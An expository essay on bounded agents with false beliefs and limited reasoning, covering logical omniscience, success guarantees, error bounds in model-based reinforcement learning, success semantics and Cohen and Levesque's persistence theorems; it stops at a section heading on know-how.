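# How agents with limited reasoning and false beliefs can still achieve their goals

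## Agents, false beliefs and what it means to show that an agent succeeds

A bounded agent, meaning one with limited time, memory or computing power, cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows. Some of its beliefs will be false, including a few about arithmetic or logic that it could have corrected just by thinking longer. People have the same limits and still catch trains, build bridges and win at chess. The theory of bounded agents is about when such success is more than luck, and under what conditions someone can prove that an agent with imperfect reasoning and some false beliefs will reach its goal.

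Logicians, decision theorists, learning theorists and automated planning researchers have worked on parts of this question, mostly using different terms. A few shared concepts make their results comparable.

### Agents and environments

An agent is a system that receives observations, forms beliefs and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its environment is everything that responds to those actions and produces the observations. The history is the list of all actions and observations so far, and a policy is a rule that determines the agent's next action after each possible history. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), illustrates this with a robot. Its actions are the movements of its motors and the data it sends over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its history is all the data that has gone in or out.

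A policy is an abstract object, in effect a huge table that pairs histories with actions, but a physical machine has to produce the actions on time. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian separate the policy from the program that runs on a given machine. The machine carries out only so many instructions per time step, and if the program is still computing when the step ends, the agent does nothing or repeats its last action. In tournament chess, for example, a program that searches every line of play to the end of the game would pick the best move in each position, but it might take 10^50 times too long, and it would lose on the clock. No program on that machine carries out the perfect policy, even though the policy exists as a mathematical object.

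Russell and Subramanian also place the goal outside the agent. The designer scores the sequence of states that the environment goes through, and the agent need not represent that score. Success is therefore a fact about the environment. If the goal is to deliver a parcel, the agent succeeds when the parcel arrives, even if it believes the delivery failed.

### Logical omniscience and minimal rationality

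Logical omniscience is the idealisation that an agent believes every logical consequence of what it believes. Theorists rarely assume it deliberately. It follows from the standard way of modelling knowledge, which describes an agent by the set of worlds it considers possible and counts a statement as known when it holds in all of them. Logical truths hold in every world, so the agent knows them all. If the agent knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, then both hold in every world it considers possible, so ψ holds in those worlds too and the agent knows ψ.

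Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, point to places where assuming logical omniscience does harm. Cryptographers, for example, reason about adversaries who cannot factor a large number, but a logically omniscient adversary would know the factors at once. The logician Rohit Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, notes that under the same assumption, anyone who knew the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, would know all its theorems.

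No bounded agent comes close to believing everything that follows from its beliefs. In *Minimal Rationality*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1981) observes that even one belief has infinitely many consequences, most of them too long to state in a lifetime. Even a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy, and all the time until the heat death of the universe, would face the same limit. He calls this the "finitary predicament".

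A milder ideal requires the agent to draw only the consequences that look useful to it. This ideal also fails. Cherniak's example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Many people had wanted all their lives to know whether it followed from axioms they accepted and could not find out, yet nobody concluded that they didn't accept the axioms. Even trying to meet the milder ideal would be foolish, because a creature in danger has more urgent things to do than perfect its deductions.

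Cherniak proposes minimal rationality in its place. This requires an agent to make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful given its beliefs and desires, to attempt some of the actions that seem appropriate, and to remove some of its inconsistencies. The agent must also avoid enough inappropriate actions, because otherwise a creature acting at random would eventually qualify. Someone who believes that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that they are standing below the dam can infer that they are in danger. A person who never drew such conclusions, even obvious and urgent ones, would not count as having those beliefs at all, but a person who occasionally misses one still does. How much rationality to expect depends on the creature's psychology. Easy inferences count for more than hard ones, and an inference counts for more when its premises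 are in mind together than when they are stored in different parts of memory.

Cherniak accepts that "some" is vague. The larger difficulty for the present question is that he was asking what it takes to have beliefs, which requires little rationality. A minimally rational agent can miss the one inference that would have let it escape the flood. To show that an agent succeeds, we also have to specify something about its environment and which inferences it gets right.

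### Three kinds of false belief

An agent can be wrong about the present state of its environment. Parikh borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Marcus in which a thirsty man and his dog react the same way to a mirage, both believing they see water. An agent can also be wrong about how the world works. The person below the dam may be right that it is raining but wrong to think the rain will break the dam.

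Other false beliefs are logical errors, which calculation or proof alone could show to be false. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs five cents, but the tempting answer is ten. Parikh quotes figures from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's Nobel lecture showing that 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got this problem wrong.

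Mistakes in chess can be almost purely logical. The players see the whole board and know the rules, yet a poor player still moves into a checkmate two moves away. In *Logical omniscience*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses this case to argue that "false belief" is the wrong description of the mistake. The player knew where the bishop could go and what would follow from each reply, but had not combined these facts. On Schwarz's account, the player failed to access information they already had. He sees little gain in saying that the player believed in some impossible situation where the move was safe.

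He may well be right about the psychology. It matters less for a theory of success, because either way the player moves as if the position were safe and loses. Parikh's own proposal, to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices, including which sentences it agrees to, suits this purpose better. He then distinguishes an incomplete reasoner, which fails to endorse something that follows from what it endorses, from an incoherent one, which denies it. In Plato's *Meno*, a slave boy who can calculate areas correctly says that a square with twice the area needs sides twice as long. Doubling a side of two gives an area of sixteen, when he wanted eight. The boy is incoherent in Parikh's sense, and incoherence is more dangerous for an agent because it acts on the falsehood, where a merely incomplete reasoner might hold back.

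### Why ordinary probability theory does not help with logic

The usual treatment for ignorance is probability. An agent unsure of the weather, or of the strength of dams, spreads its confidence over the possibilities and shifts it as observations come in. For logic and arithmetic this breaks down at the first step. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain why with a digit of π. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. A mathematical truth follows from anything, so it follows from 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, if A implies B then P(A) ≤ P(B). Hence

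P(φ) ≥ P(1 + 1 = 2) = 1.

If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives P(φ) = 0. An agent that has not computed the digit and sensibly assigns φ a probability of 10% therefore violates the laws of probability.

The best-known defence of those laws is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent considers individually acceptable but that together lose money in every possible world. An agent 90% confident that the digit is not a 7 will pay 89 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is not a 7. If the digit is a 7, that ticket is worthless in every logically possible world. But the bookmaker has to know the digit to exploit the agent this way, and the agent could protect itself against all such bets only by being logically omniscient.

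Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, draws on a 1967 idea of Ian Hacking's to change which worlds are used to judge a choice. A choice is irrational only if some alternative does better in every world that the agent has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. A student halfway through the truth table for ((p → q) → p) → p, a tautology called Peirce's Law, can therefore be unsure of it without being irrational. Pettigrew still requires omniscience of ideal agents, which have no limits on computing or storage.

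That allows for logical uncertainty but doesn't determine which probabilities to assign. Starting from any reasonable assignment and revising it whenever a proof is found works poorly. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, explains why. By a consequence of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. The agent therefore starts without any correct hypothesis, and its beliefs fluctuate as proofs arrive when they should settle. Garrabrant and colleagues address this problem with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and refining them over time.

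### A courier at ten junctions

A courier is taking a parcel to a town. The route has ten junctions with two roads at each, and the right road depends on the total of a long column of figures posted at the junction. The courier has to move on before it can add up the whole column, so it uses a shortcut, perhaps adding only the largest figures. The shortcut picks the right road 90% of the time, independently at each junction. The courier can see where it is and understands how the totals relate to the roads. Its only false beliefs are logical errors, about one per trip.

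The 90% is a probability over the columns the courier happens to meet. The total of any particular column is fixed, so the shortcut's answer for that column is necessarily right or necessarily wrong, and under the laws of probability its chance of being right is either 1 or 0. Russell and Subramanian let the designer put a probability distribution over environments and average the agent's score across them. This is consistent with ordinary probability, because the distribution describes which problem comes up and doesn't treat the answer to any problem as uncertain.

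If the courier has no way to correct a mistake, it arrives only when all ten choices are right, which has probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. This is far better than the one chance in 1,024 it would have by tossing a coin at each junction, but it still loses about two parcels in three. To arrive nine times in ten, the courier would need a shortcut that is right about 99% of the time at each junction. If there were a hundred junctions, the courier would arrive less than once in 37,000 trips with the original shortcut.

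Accuracy per decision doesn't by itself determine the chance of success, which also depends heavily on whether failures are independent. If the shortcut failed either at every junction of a trip or at none, the courier would arrive 90% of the time. If every trip contained exactly one failure, the courier would never arrive, though the shortcut would still be right at nine junctions in ten.

### What a success guarantee can establish

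A success guarantee is a theorem that an agent reaches its goal, or does nearly as well as a stated standard, in every environment of a stated class. These theorems vary greatly in strength.

The strictest way to show that an agent succeeds is to show that it is certain to succeed. In planning research, a plan is "strong" if every course of events that could unfold under it ends at the goal. Bonet and Geffner (2019), in *Qualitative Numerical Planning*, compare such a plan to a winning strategy against an adversary. The courier has no strong plan, since an adversary would post columns on which the shortcut fails. At the other extreme, *The Planning Spectrum* (2011) describes "weak" plans, under which at least one course of events reaches the goal. The courier has a weak plan, but this doesn't distinguish the courier from someone tossing coins, who has one too.

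A "strong cyclic" plan lies between them and keeps the goal within reach from every state the agent might get into. *The Planning Spectrum* gives the example "pick up an object until succeed". Bonet and Geffner compare such a plan to a winning strategy against nature, where outcomes are determined by chance rather than by a hostile opponent. The agent then reaches the goal with probability 1. This is slightly weaker than certainty, because an endless run of bad luck is still conceivable, and there is no limit on how long the agent may take. The courier doesn't meet even this standard if it cannot recover from a wrong turn.

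A guarantee can also hold with a stated probability below 1. The courier's guarantee, with probability 0.35, is weak, but it applies to a single trip of known length.

Learning theorists often prove guarantees about the long run instead. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) calls a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if the value it obtains converges to that of the best policy in every environment of the class. The weak form concerns only the average over time, so the agent may keep making bad mistakes forever, provided that the fraction of time it spends on them shrinks to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs a policy for an agent that looks only a bounded distance ahead. This policy achieves the strong form with probability 1 in every computable probabilistic environment, which is an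 enormous class. But the guarantee doesn't imply anything about performance on a particular day, so a courier that had it might still lose its first nine hundred parcels.

Finally, a theorem can compare the agent with the best program that its own machine could run, a standard that Russell and Subramanian call bounded optimality. Some program always meets this standard if the machine can hold only finitely many programs, but even the best one may be bad. If no program that is fast enough beats the shortcut, the courier meets the standard even though two parcels in three go missing. Results about regret have the same limitation. Regret is the difference between what an agent obtains and what the best policy in some comparison class would have obtained, so an agent can have small regret and still do badly if every policy in the class does badly.

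### Who gives the proof

Most guarantees that an agent will succeed come from a designer outside the agent, who may use facts the agent lacks. According to Russell and Subramanian, the designer specifies the environment, the score and the class of machines, proposes a way to construct the program, and proves that the construction works. For the courier, the designer needs to know the 90% figure and that the errors are independent, but doesn't have to add up any columns. The designer can therefore prove things about an agent with false beliefs without knowing which of its beliefs are false.

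The agent cannot view its problem from outside. Demski and Garrabrant point out that whoever writes down a decision problem has already divided the world into an agent and an environment with an agent-shaped hole, "which is most of the work". An agent inside the world does not observe the function that connects its actions to their results, and it has to reason with the same beliefs whose accuracy is in doubt.

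Suppose the courier accepts every answer that its shortcut produces. It believes that it chose correctly at each of the ten junctions, so it concludes that it is on the road to the town, while the designer puts the chance of that at 0.35. The courier could also arrive at 0.35 if, like the designer, it treated its answers as the output of a rule that errs one time in ten, but it would then be trusting its estimate of the rule and its own multiplication. If it insisted on a formal proof that its reasoning is reliable, it would face the limits that Löb's theorem places on what a consistent system can prove about the truth of its own conclusions.

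## When a false belief still leads to the right action

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates imagines a man who has never been to Larissa but has the right opinion about which road goes there. This man will guide travellers as well as someone who knows the way. Socrates sees only one advantage in knowledge, which is that it lasts. People tend to lose opinions that they haven't secured by reasoning, and Socrates compares these opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran away unless someone tied them up. A bounded agent cannot derive most of what it acts on, so it helps that right opinion can guide action as well as knowledge does.

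Socrates still requires the guide's opinion to be true, but a guide with a false opinion may also reach Larissa. He will arrive late if he thinks a thirty-five-mile road is only thirty miles long, but being wrong about who built the road won't delay him.

### True beliefs and successful actions

In 1927 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a tighter connection between truth and success. In his example, a chicken avoids a certain kind of caterpillar, which is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous. Ramsey suggested that behaving this way might count as believing that they are poisonous, and that the belief is true when the behaviour is useful. In 1990 J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs. On his account, the condition that makes a belief true is the one that guarantees that actions based on it fulfil the agent's desires. Philosophers call this theory success semantics.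 Nanay (2012) points out in *Success semantics* that Ramsey had only simple beliefs in mind and expressly excluded those that people put into words.

One objection is that people can also succeed by acting on false beliefs. Gamester (2017), in *Truth*, describes a game show in which the host puts a cheque for a million pounds into box X, and the contestant wins by picking the box that holds it. Alison picks X and wins. On Bryan's turn, someone secretly moves the cheque to box Y, and he loses by picking X. Callum also picks X after the cheque has been secretly moved, but a billionaire in the audience who loves box X is so pleased with his choice that she gives him a million pounds. Callum gets what he wanted by acting on his false belief that the cheque is in X.

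The usual reply is that true beliefs lead to success whatever the agent wants, whereas Callum's belief worked for one desire. Dokic and Engel (2004) hold this view in *Ramsey’s Principle Re-Situated*, though they offer it as a link between truth and success, not as a definition of truth. It covers the actions that a belief would cause as well as those it does cause. If Callum had wanted to win a side bet on where the cheque was, the same belief would have made him lose. Dokic and Engel also mention a false belief that helps more systematically. Someone who wrongly believes that they won't get hurt in a coming fight may fight better, but that belief would serve them badly if they were deciding whether to wear armour.

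Every action also depends on several beliefs at once, so a single success cannot show which of them were true. Two beliefs may even be false in ways that cancel out, so that the action still succeeds. Nanay describes the standard answer to this problem, which treats beliefs like the unknowns in simultaneous equations. For example, the belief that the cookies are in the cupboard helps to produce many actions, combined with different beliefs each time. Its content is whatever must be true for all those actions to succeed when the other beliefs are true.

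Gamester calls Callum's success a coincidence. The reason he picked box X has no connection to the reason picking it made him rich. Alison's choice made her rich because what she believed was true. A guarantee of success needs some connection between what the agent believes and what happens, but the belief doesn't have to be true. If the billionaire came to every show and always rewarded picking box X, a producer who knew this could prove that every contestant who believes the cheque is in X will get rich, wherever the cheque is.

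True beliefs do not guarantee success. Someone may be right that the cookies are in the kitchen cupboard and still find it locked. Dokic and Engel cite the philosopher John Perry, who notes that a person reaching for a glass of water in much weaker gravity would get the water all over their face. Whyte answered that agents also believe that nothing stands in their way, and that they succeed if this belief is true as well. Nanay objects that people can act without this belief, as long as they don't positively believe that there is an obstacle. And if the extra belief is defined as whatever else has to be true for the action to succeed, the theory becomes true by definition and explains nothing.

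Nanay makes the weaker claim that correct representations make success more likely, and he applies it only to the simple mental states that directly guide movement. A thesis also titled *Success Semantics* accepts this weaker link but starts from whole sets of beliefs, as Whyte did. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) argues that revisions like Nanay's, and like Dokic and Engel's, leave the theory's main problems unsolved.

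Success semantics, a theory of meaning, fits awkwardly with agents that hold beliefs by degrees. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* gives the example of Ida, who is 50% confident of something and accepts a free bet that pays $500 if it is false. Her action succeeds exactly when what she half believes is false. For agents like Ida, it is more useful to ask how far their degrees of belief can be off before their choices change.

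### How wrong an agent can be before a choice changes

Suppose that an agent has to pick one action from a list. Write v(a) for the true value of action a and w(a) for the agent's estimate of it, and suppose that no estimate is off by more than ε. Let a be the best action, and suppose that it beats every other action b by more than 2ε. Then

w(a) ≥ v(a) − ε > v(b) + ε ≥ w(b).

The agent therefore ranks a first and chooses it, even if all its estimates are false. If the lead is 2ε or less, the agent may wrongly choose another action b, but only if w(b) ≥ w(a). In that case v(b) ≥ w(b) − ε ≥ w(a) − ε ≥ v(a) − 2ε, so it loses at most 2ε.

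Say that one road takes 60 minutes and another takes 75. A courier who misjudges each road's time by at most 7 minutes always takes the faster road, because the two errors add up to at most 14 minutes, which is less than the 15-minute difference between the roads. With errors of up to 8 minutes, the courier might expect the fast road to take 68 minutes and the slow one 67, and would then take the slow road and lose 15 minutes.

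The argument also covers logical errors, because it doesn't depend on where errors come from. Suppose the left road is correct whenever the figures posted at the junction add up to more than 10,000. The courier adds only the large figures and mistakes the result for the total, and the figures it skips never add up to more than 200. It may have a false belief about arithmetic at every junction, but it still chooses correctly unless the real total is between 10,000 and 10,200. The shortcut's failure rate therefore depends on how often totals fall in that range, and hardly at all on how often the courier's sums are wrong.

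Large errors can also be harmless if they affect all the options alike. A courier who thinks that every route takes an hour longer than it does will still choose the fastest one. The 2ε condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. An agent can sometimes check it using its own estimates. If the agent is right that its estimates are within ε, and one action leads by more than 2ε in those estimates, the same inequalities show that this action is the best, even if the agent's other beliefs are false.

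### Small errors over many steps

Most goals take more than one action, and errors about what each action leads to can add up. To see how fast, suppose the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and the agent can collect at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In general, the maximum is 1/(1 − γ).

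The agent's model of its environment gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. The rewards in the model are correct, but the probabilities are slightly wrong. The usual measure of this error is total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability in the model and its true probability. If the model puts the chance of rain at 71% when it is really 70%, the error is 0.01. Let ε be the largest such error across all states and actions.

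Now take any fixed policy. Let D be the most by which the model misjudges the policy's value, over all possible starting states. The reward for the current step is the same in the model and in reality, so the whole error comes from what follows, which γ discounts once. Part of it comes from misjudging the value of the next state, and this is at most D. The rest comes from giving the wrong probabilities to the next states. The values of those states lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so moving a probability of ε from one to another changes the average by at most ε/(1 − γ). Therefore

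D ≤ γD + γε/(1 − γ), and so D ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

An agent that acts on the model follows the policy that looks best in it. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves the 2ε result for whole policies, using the same chain of inequalities as for single actions. The agent therefore loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ)² compared with the best possible policy.

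With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.18 out of a possible 10. With ε = 0.01, it is 1.8, which is already a serious loss.

Tětek and colleagues obtain a slightly sharper bound by running the environment and the model side by side, with their random events linked so that the two agree as often as possible. At each step they diverge with probability at most ε, so they still agree after k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k, just as the courier's chance over ten junctions fell to 0.9^10. The discounted rewards at stake add up to a maximum loss of 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

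| Discount γ | Model error ε | Most an agent can collect | Loss, simple bound | Loss, sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.178 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 18 (no use) | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 100 | 19.8 | 18.0 |

In the last row, the agent looks further ahead. Its model is as accurate as in the first row, but it can now lose 18% of what is available, up from less than 2%. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes 1/(1 − γ) as the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent, and notes that the loss grows with its square. A step that leads somewhere unexpected can spoil all the rewards that come after it, and this can happen at every step. Mistakes about the rewards themselves do less damage, because they don't send the agent anywhere unexpected. Tětek and colleagues' result for that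 case implies that an agent that misjudges every reward by 0.001 loses at most 0.02 when γ is 0.9.

Reinforcement learning researchers call the bound on misjudged values the simulation lemma and usually credit it to Kearns and Singh. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version whose constant is twice as large, but which replaces the model's largest error with its average error over the states and actions the policy encounters. A model can therefore be badly wrong about states a policy never reaches and still give an accurate value for that policy. This helps less with choosing a policy, because the agent also has to judge the policies it rejects and may never find out that it misjudged them.

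Better mathematical analysis is unlikely to solve the problem. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), by Lobel and Parr, proves a bound on the error in estimated values that cannot be improved, even in its constants. Under this bound, the value error grows less than proportionally with the model's error. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues from this result that the dependence on the horizon is unavoidable, so progress has to come from training the model differently.

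Tětek and colleagues also construct a case where the loss nearly reaches their bound. In effect, a machine gives a reward of 1 at every step until it breaks. One setting never breaks it, and another breaks it with probability 0.002 per step. The agent believes that both settings break it with probability 0.001, so each estimate is off by 0.001 and the agent sees no reason to prefer the safe setting. If it always chooses the risky one, it collects 9.823 instead of 10, a loss of 0.177.

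Errors in real models are rarely arranged to do the most harm, but Tětek and colleagues show that even random, independent errors can produce an expected loss of at least a sixteenth of the bound in a suitably built environment.

### Errors of belief and errors of choice

These bounds assume the agent works out perfectly which policy is best according to its model. Tětek and colleagues also drop that assumption, for agents that can rewrite themselves. At each step, such an agent chooses an action and the policy it will follow from the next step on. If it maximises perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs, it never adopts a policy it believes is worse, and its loss stays under the same bound however long it runs.

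An agent that chooses slightly badly has no such protection. Suppose its plan, judged from the start, falls short of the best plan by at most 0.18, with γ = 0.9. The agent can collect the full reward for 39 steps and then turn itself into an agent that collects nothing. Its loss from step 40 onward, measured at that step, is 10, the maximum possible, but discounting reduces this to about 0.16 at the start, which is within the limit. In general, an agent within ε of the best plan at the start can have a loss as large as ε/γ^(t−1) when measured at step t, up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

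These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will deteriorate this way. They also assume that the agent can rewrite itself without restriction and that nobody steps in to correct it. If discounted reward is all that matters, the agent has lost almost nothing. The deterioration is a problem when a designer uses discounting only to make the calculation manageable and cares about step 40 as much as about step 1.

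This makes the earlier result somewhat less reassuring for bounded agents. In the stable case, the agent has false beliefs about the world but calculates perfectly what to do given those beliefs. A logical error is typically an error in that calculation. The agent may have exactly the right model and still misjudge which policy is best under it, just as a chess player who knows all the rules can misjudge a move. If the misjudgements are small, the 2ε result still limits the loss, but only as evaluated at the time of choosing. To keep the loss small later, the agent has to choose a nearly optimal policy again after every history it might reach.

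### Wrong beliefs that suffice for a goal

The bounds cover beliefs that are close to the truth, but some beliefs that are far from it still serve the agent well. In *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Rakow (2023) asks what a self-driving car or similar system must perceive and know to achieve its goals. The framework comes from the earlier *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (2022), where "doxastic" means "relating to belief".

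Rakow distinguishes three kinds of strategy. A truth-observing strategy selects actions based on the facts themselves, and it shows the best that any system could do. A doxastic strategy selects actions based only on the sequence of beliefs the system has held, which may be false. A possible-worlds strategy is one the system tries out mentally in the situations it considers possible. Rakow calls a system autonomous if it always takes an action that looks best in this mental trial.

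In the running example, a car's goals are to turn across the path of an oncoming car and, above all, to avoid a collision. Turning is safe if the oncoming car is red, because red cars are hasty and will have cleared the junction in time, but it causes a crash if the oncoming car is blue, because blue cars are slow. The car cannot detect how hasty the other driver is, and its colour sensor permanently swaps red and blue.

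If the car trusts its sensor and its other beliefs are accurate, it makes the worst possible choice every time, driving on when it could turn and turning into the path of slow cars. An engineer who knows about the fault could compensate by adding a rule that also swaps the actions. The car would then behave perfectly, but its actions would make no sense given its beliefs. Rakow counts such behaviour as automatic rather than autonomous.

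Adding more false beliefs can also produce the right behaviour. In Rakow's Example 16, the car always has the other car's colour wrong, and in the situations it imagines, it should not turn in front of a red car. Its beliefs are also coarse and change abruptly from one moment to the next. Yet the car chooses rationally given its beliefs and does as well as if it knew the truth, because its mistakes about colour and about what colour means cancel out.

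An engineer can arrange this on purpose, so it doesn't depend on luck as Callum's success did. Rakow proves that an algorithm can determine whether any method of forming beliefs lets a rational system do as well as one that sees the truth, and can construct such a method if it exists. The algorithm needs a model of the world, a list of goals, the available observations and a finite stock of possible beliefs. It relabels each action in the world model with the beliefs that would make that action look best, then searches for a winning strategy in which the system picks beliefs instead of actions. The search can take an enormous amount of computation in the worst case, but the engineer does it in advance.

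A belief can also be true but too imprecise to act on. In one variant, the car correctly believes that it started from one of two positions, but doesn't know which. At a certain point, it should turn if it started from one position and drive straight on if it started from the other, so it cannot make a rational decision. A fixed rule from an engineer who knew the starting position would still have worked.

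The guarantee holds only for the engineer's model of the world, and Rakow leaves the gap between that model and reality to later stages of design. It also holds only for the listed goals. A car whose errors about colour cancel out would fail if someone asked it to report the other car's colour. Dokic and Engel's test requires success whatever the agent wants, so it would expose the car's false beliefs. The wider the range of goals an agent has to achieve, the fewer such errors it can make and still succeed.

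### States that an agent wrongly merges or splits

A bounded agent can rarely store every detail of its environment, so it treats many different situations as the same. In Rakow's example, a car approaching a pedestrian crossing has to slow down if people want to cross, whatever the colour of their shirts and however many there are. Treating all these situations as one doesn't make the car's choice any worse, because the same action is best in each. If saving time is also a goal, the number of pedestrians matters, since a large group may make a detour worthwhile.

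The forum post *Goal-directedness* describes a case where treating two different things as the same does leave an agent worse off. An animal cannot tell poisonous berries from sweet ones. Eating a poisonous berry is worth −100 and eating a sweet one +2. If one plant in fifty is poisonous, the average is 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 100 = −0.04, so the animal does best to leave all the berries alone. An onlooker who can tell them apart sees it miss good food, but its choice is right given what it can distinguish. If only one plant in a hundred were poisonous, the average would be +0.98, and the animal would do best to eat them all, even though it would occasionally be poisoned.

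An agent can also mistake one situation for two. In the post's example, a weak chess program treats its two knights as if they were not interchangeable. It has stored a winning line for an endgame with one of the knights, but it doesn't recognise the same position with the other knight and may lose. The false distinction would do no harm if the program had stored the line for each knight. Wrongly splitting a state therefore requires extra memory or learning, but it can lead to a loss only when the agent has the right action for one copy and not for the other.

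The same post describes a wasp that flies into a sugar-water trap because it overestimates its chances of getting out. If the wasp expects to leave and almost never can, its probabilities for that one place are off by nearly 1, so bounds that assume small errors don't apply.

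## Persistence: proofs that an agent who keeps its goal will reach it

When a false belief leads an agent to the wrong action, the agent may still succeed by trying again. Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, gives the example of someone who has to be at the airport by six o'clock. If no taxi stops, they might walk to a better spot, rent a car or ask a friend for a lift. Singh argues that such commitment suits agents that know little about the world and have little time to think, because deliberating carefully now and then is often better than reasoning poorly at every step.

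In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) built a logic of commitment based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention. They meant it as a specification for artificial agents. The paper includes an early attempt to prove from facts about an agent's beliefs and goals that the agent will succeed.

### Persistent goals and competence

In this logic, an agent has a persistent goal that p if it wants p to be true later, believes that p is not true yet, and will not give up the goal until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true. A courier with the persistent goal of delivering a parcel keeps going after a wrong turn, and stops only when they believe that the parcel has arrived or never will.

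An agent is competent about p if p is true whenever the agent believes it. A competent courier never believes that it has delivered the parcel when it hasn't.

Cohen and Levesque's theorem "From persistence to eventualities" applies to an agent that has a persistent goal that p and is always competent about p. If the agent doesn't come to believe, before it gives up the goal, that p will never be true, then p will be true at some time. Their proof also assumes "No infinite persistence", which means that no agent pursues a goal forever. Creel (2005) sets out the theorem and this assumption in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*.

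The proof starts from a time t when the agent no longer has the goal, which must exist because the agent doesn't pursue the goal forever. By the definition of a persistent goal, at some time no later than t the agent believed either that p was true or that p would never be true. The theorem's conditions exclude the second belief, so the agent believed that p was true. Because the agent is competent, p was true when the agent believed it.

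### Stopping too early

The conditions exclude two false beliefs. One is premature satisfaction, when the agent believes it has succeeded but hasn't. Competence rules this out. For example, a courier might leave the parcel at the wrong house and go home. The other is premature despair, when the agent wrongly believes it can never succeed. The courier might find a bridge closed and turn back, unaware of a second bridge a mile upstream.

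*Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* deals with premature despair in a framework where agents take on goals at someone's request. An agent drops a goal it believes is impossible, but it may later revise its beliefs and realise it was mistaken. If it then took up the goal again while the goal was still achievable, its despair would only have caused a delay.

The theorem allows almost any other false belief. The courier can misjudge distances and take the wrong road a dozen times. It can also deliver the parcel without noticing, because competence only rules out believing the parcel has been delivered when it hasn't. Creel points out that an agent can also be wrong about its own commitments, since the definition doesn't require it to know when it would give up.

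### Helmut Kohl on Mount Everest

This result seems too strong, and in 1992 Singh showed why with an example that Creel quotes. Suppose that Singh has the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. Singh never comes to believe that Kohl won't get there, and he never believes that Kohl is there when Kohl isn't. By the theorem, Kohl will reach the summit, even if neither man tries to make it happen and Kohl doesn't know about the goal.

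*Intentions in Time* (Goldman and Lang, 1993) raises a similar objection about cooperation. If you persuade someone to help you, the theorem lets you conclude that the job will get done. But a "helper" who waits while you do it yourself also fits Cohen and Levesque's specification.

The problem is the theorem's assumption that no agent pursues a goal for ever. If Kohl never climbs Everest, an agent that wants him to and meets the theorem's other conditions will keep that goal for ever. The assumption therefore excludes the histories in which the agent fails. Without it, the argument shows only that a competent agent that never despairs either succeeds or keeps its goal for ever. To rule out the second possibility for a real agent, a designer would already need to know that the agent will succeed, or that it will give up for some reason the definition doesn't allow.

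*Combining Intentions and Know-How* objects that "fanaticism is no cure for incompetence." An agent may well drop its goals eventually, but this change in its mind cannot make anything happen in the world.

Rao and Georgeff (1991) encountered the same problem in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (BDI stands for beliefs, desires and intentions). They used a different logic, in which the future branches according to what the agent chooses, and proved a version of the theorem for three types of commitment.

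| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | Extra condition in the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | none |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or stops believing that success is possible | it goes on believing that success is possible until it believes it has succeeded |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | it keeps the goal until it believes it has succeeded |

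Under these conditions, each type of agent eventually believes that it has succeeded, and if it is competent, it is right. Rao and Georgeff also assume that every intention eventually ends, and they acknowledge that their result holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. They therefore add a theorem about an agent that does only what it intends and keeps its beliefs as it acts, as might happen "in a world free of surprises". Even in this theorem, the agent's actions matter to the proof only because the agent still believes afterwards that success is possible. The theorem would also cover someone who wanted Kohl to be on Everest and spent every day deliberately whistling, as long as they kept believing that he might get there.

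### Adding know-how

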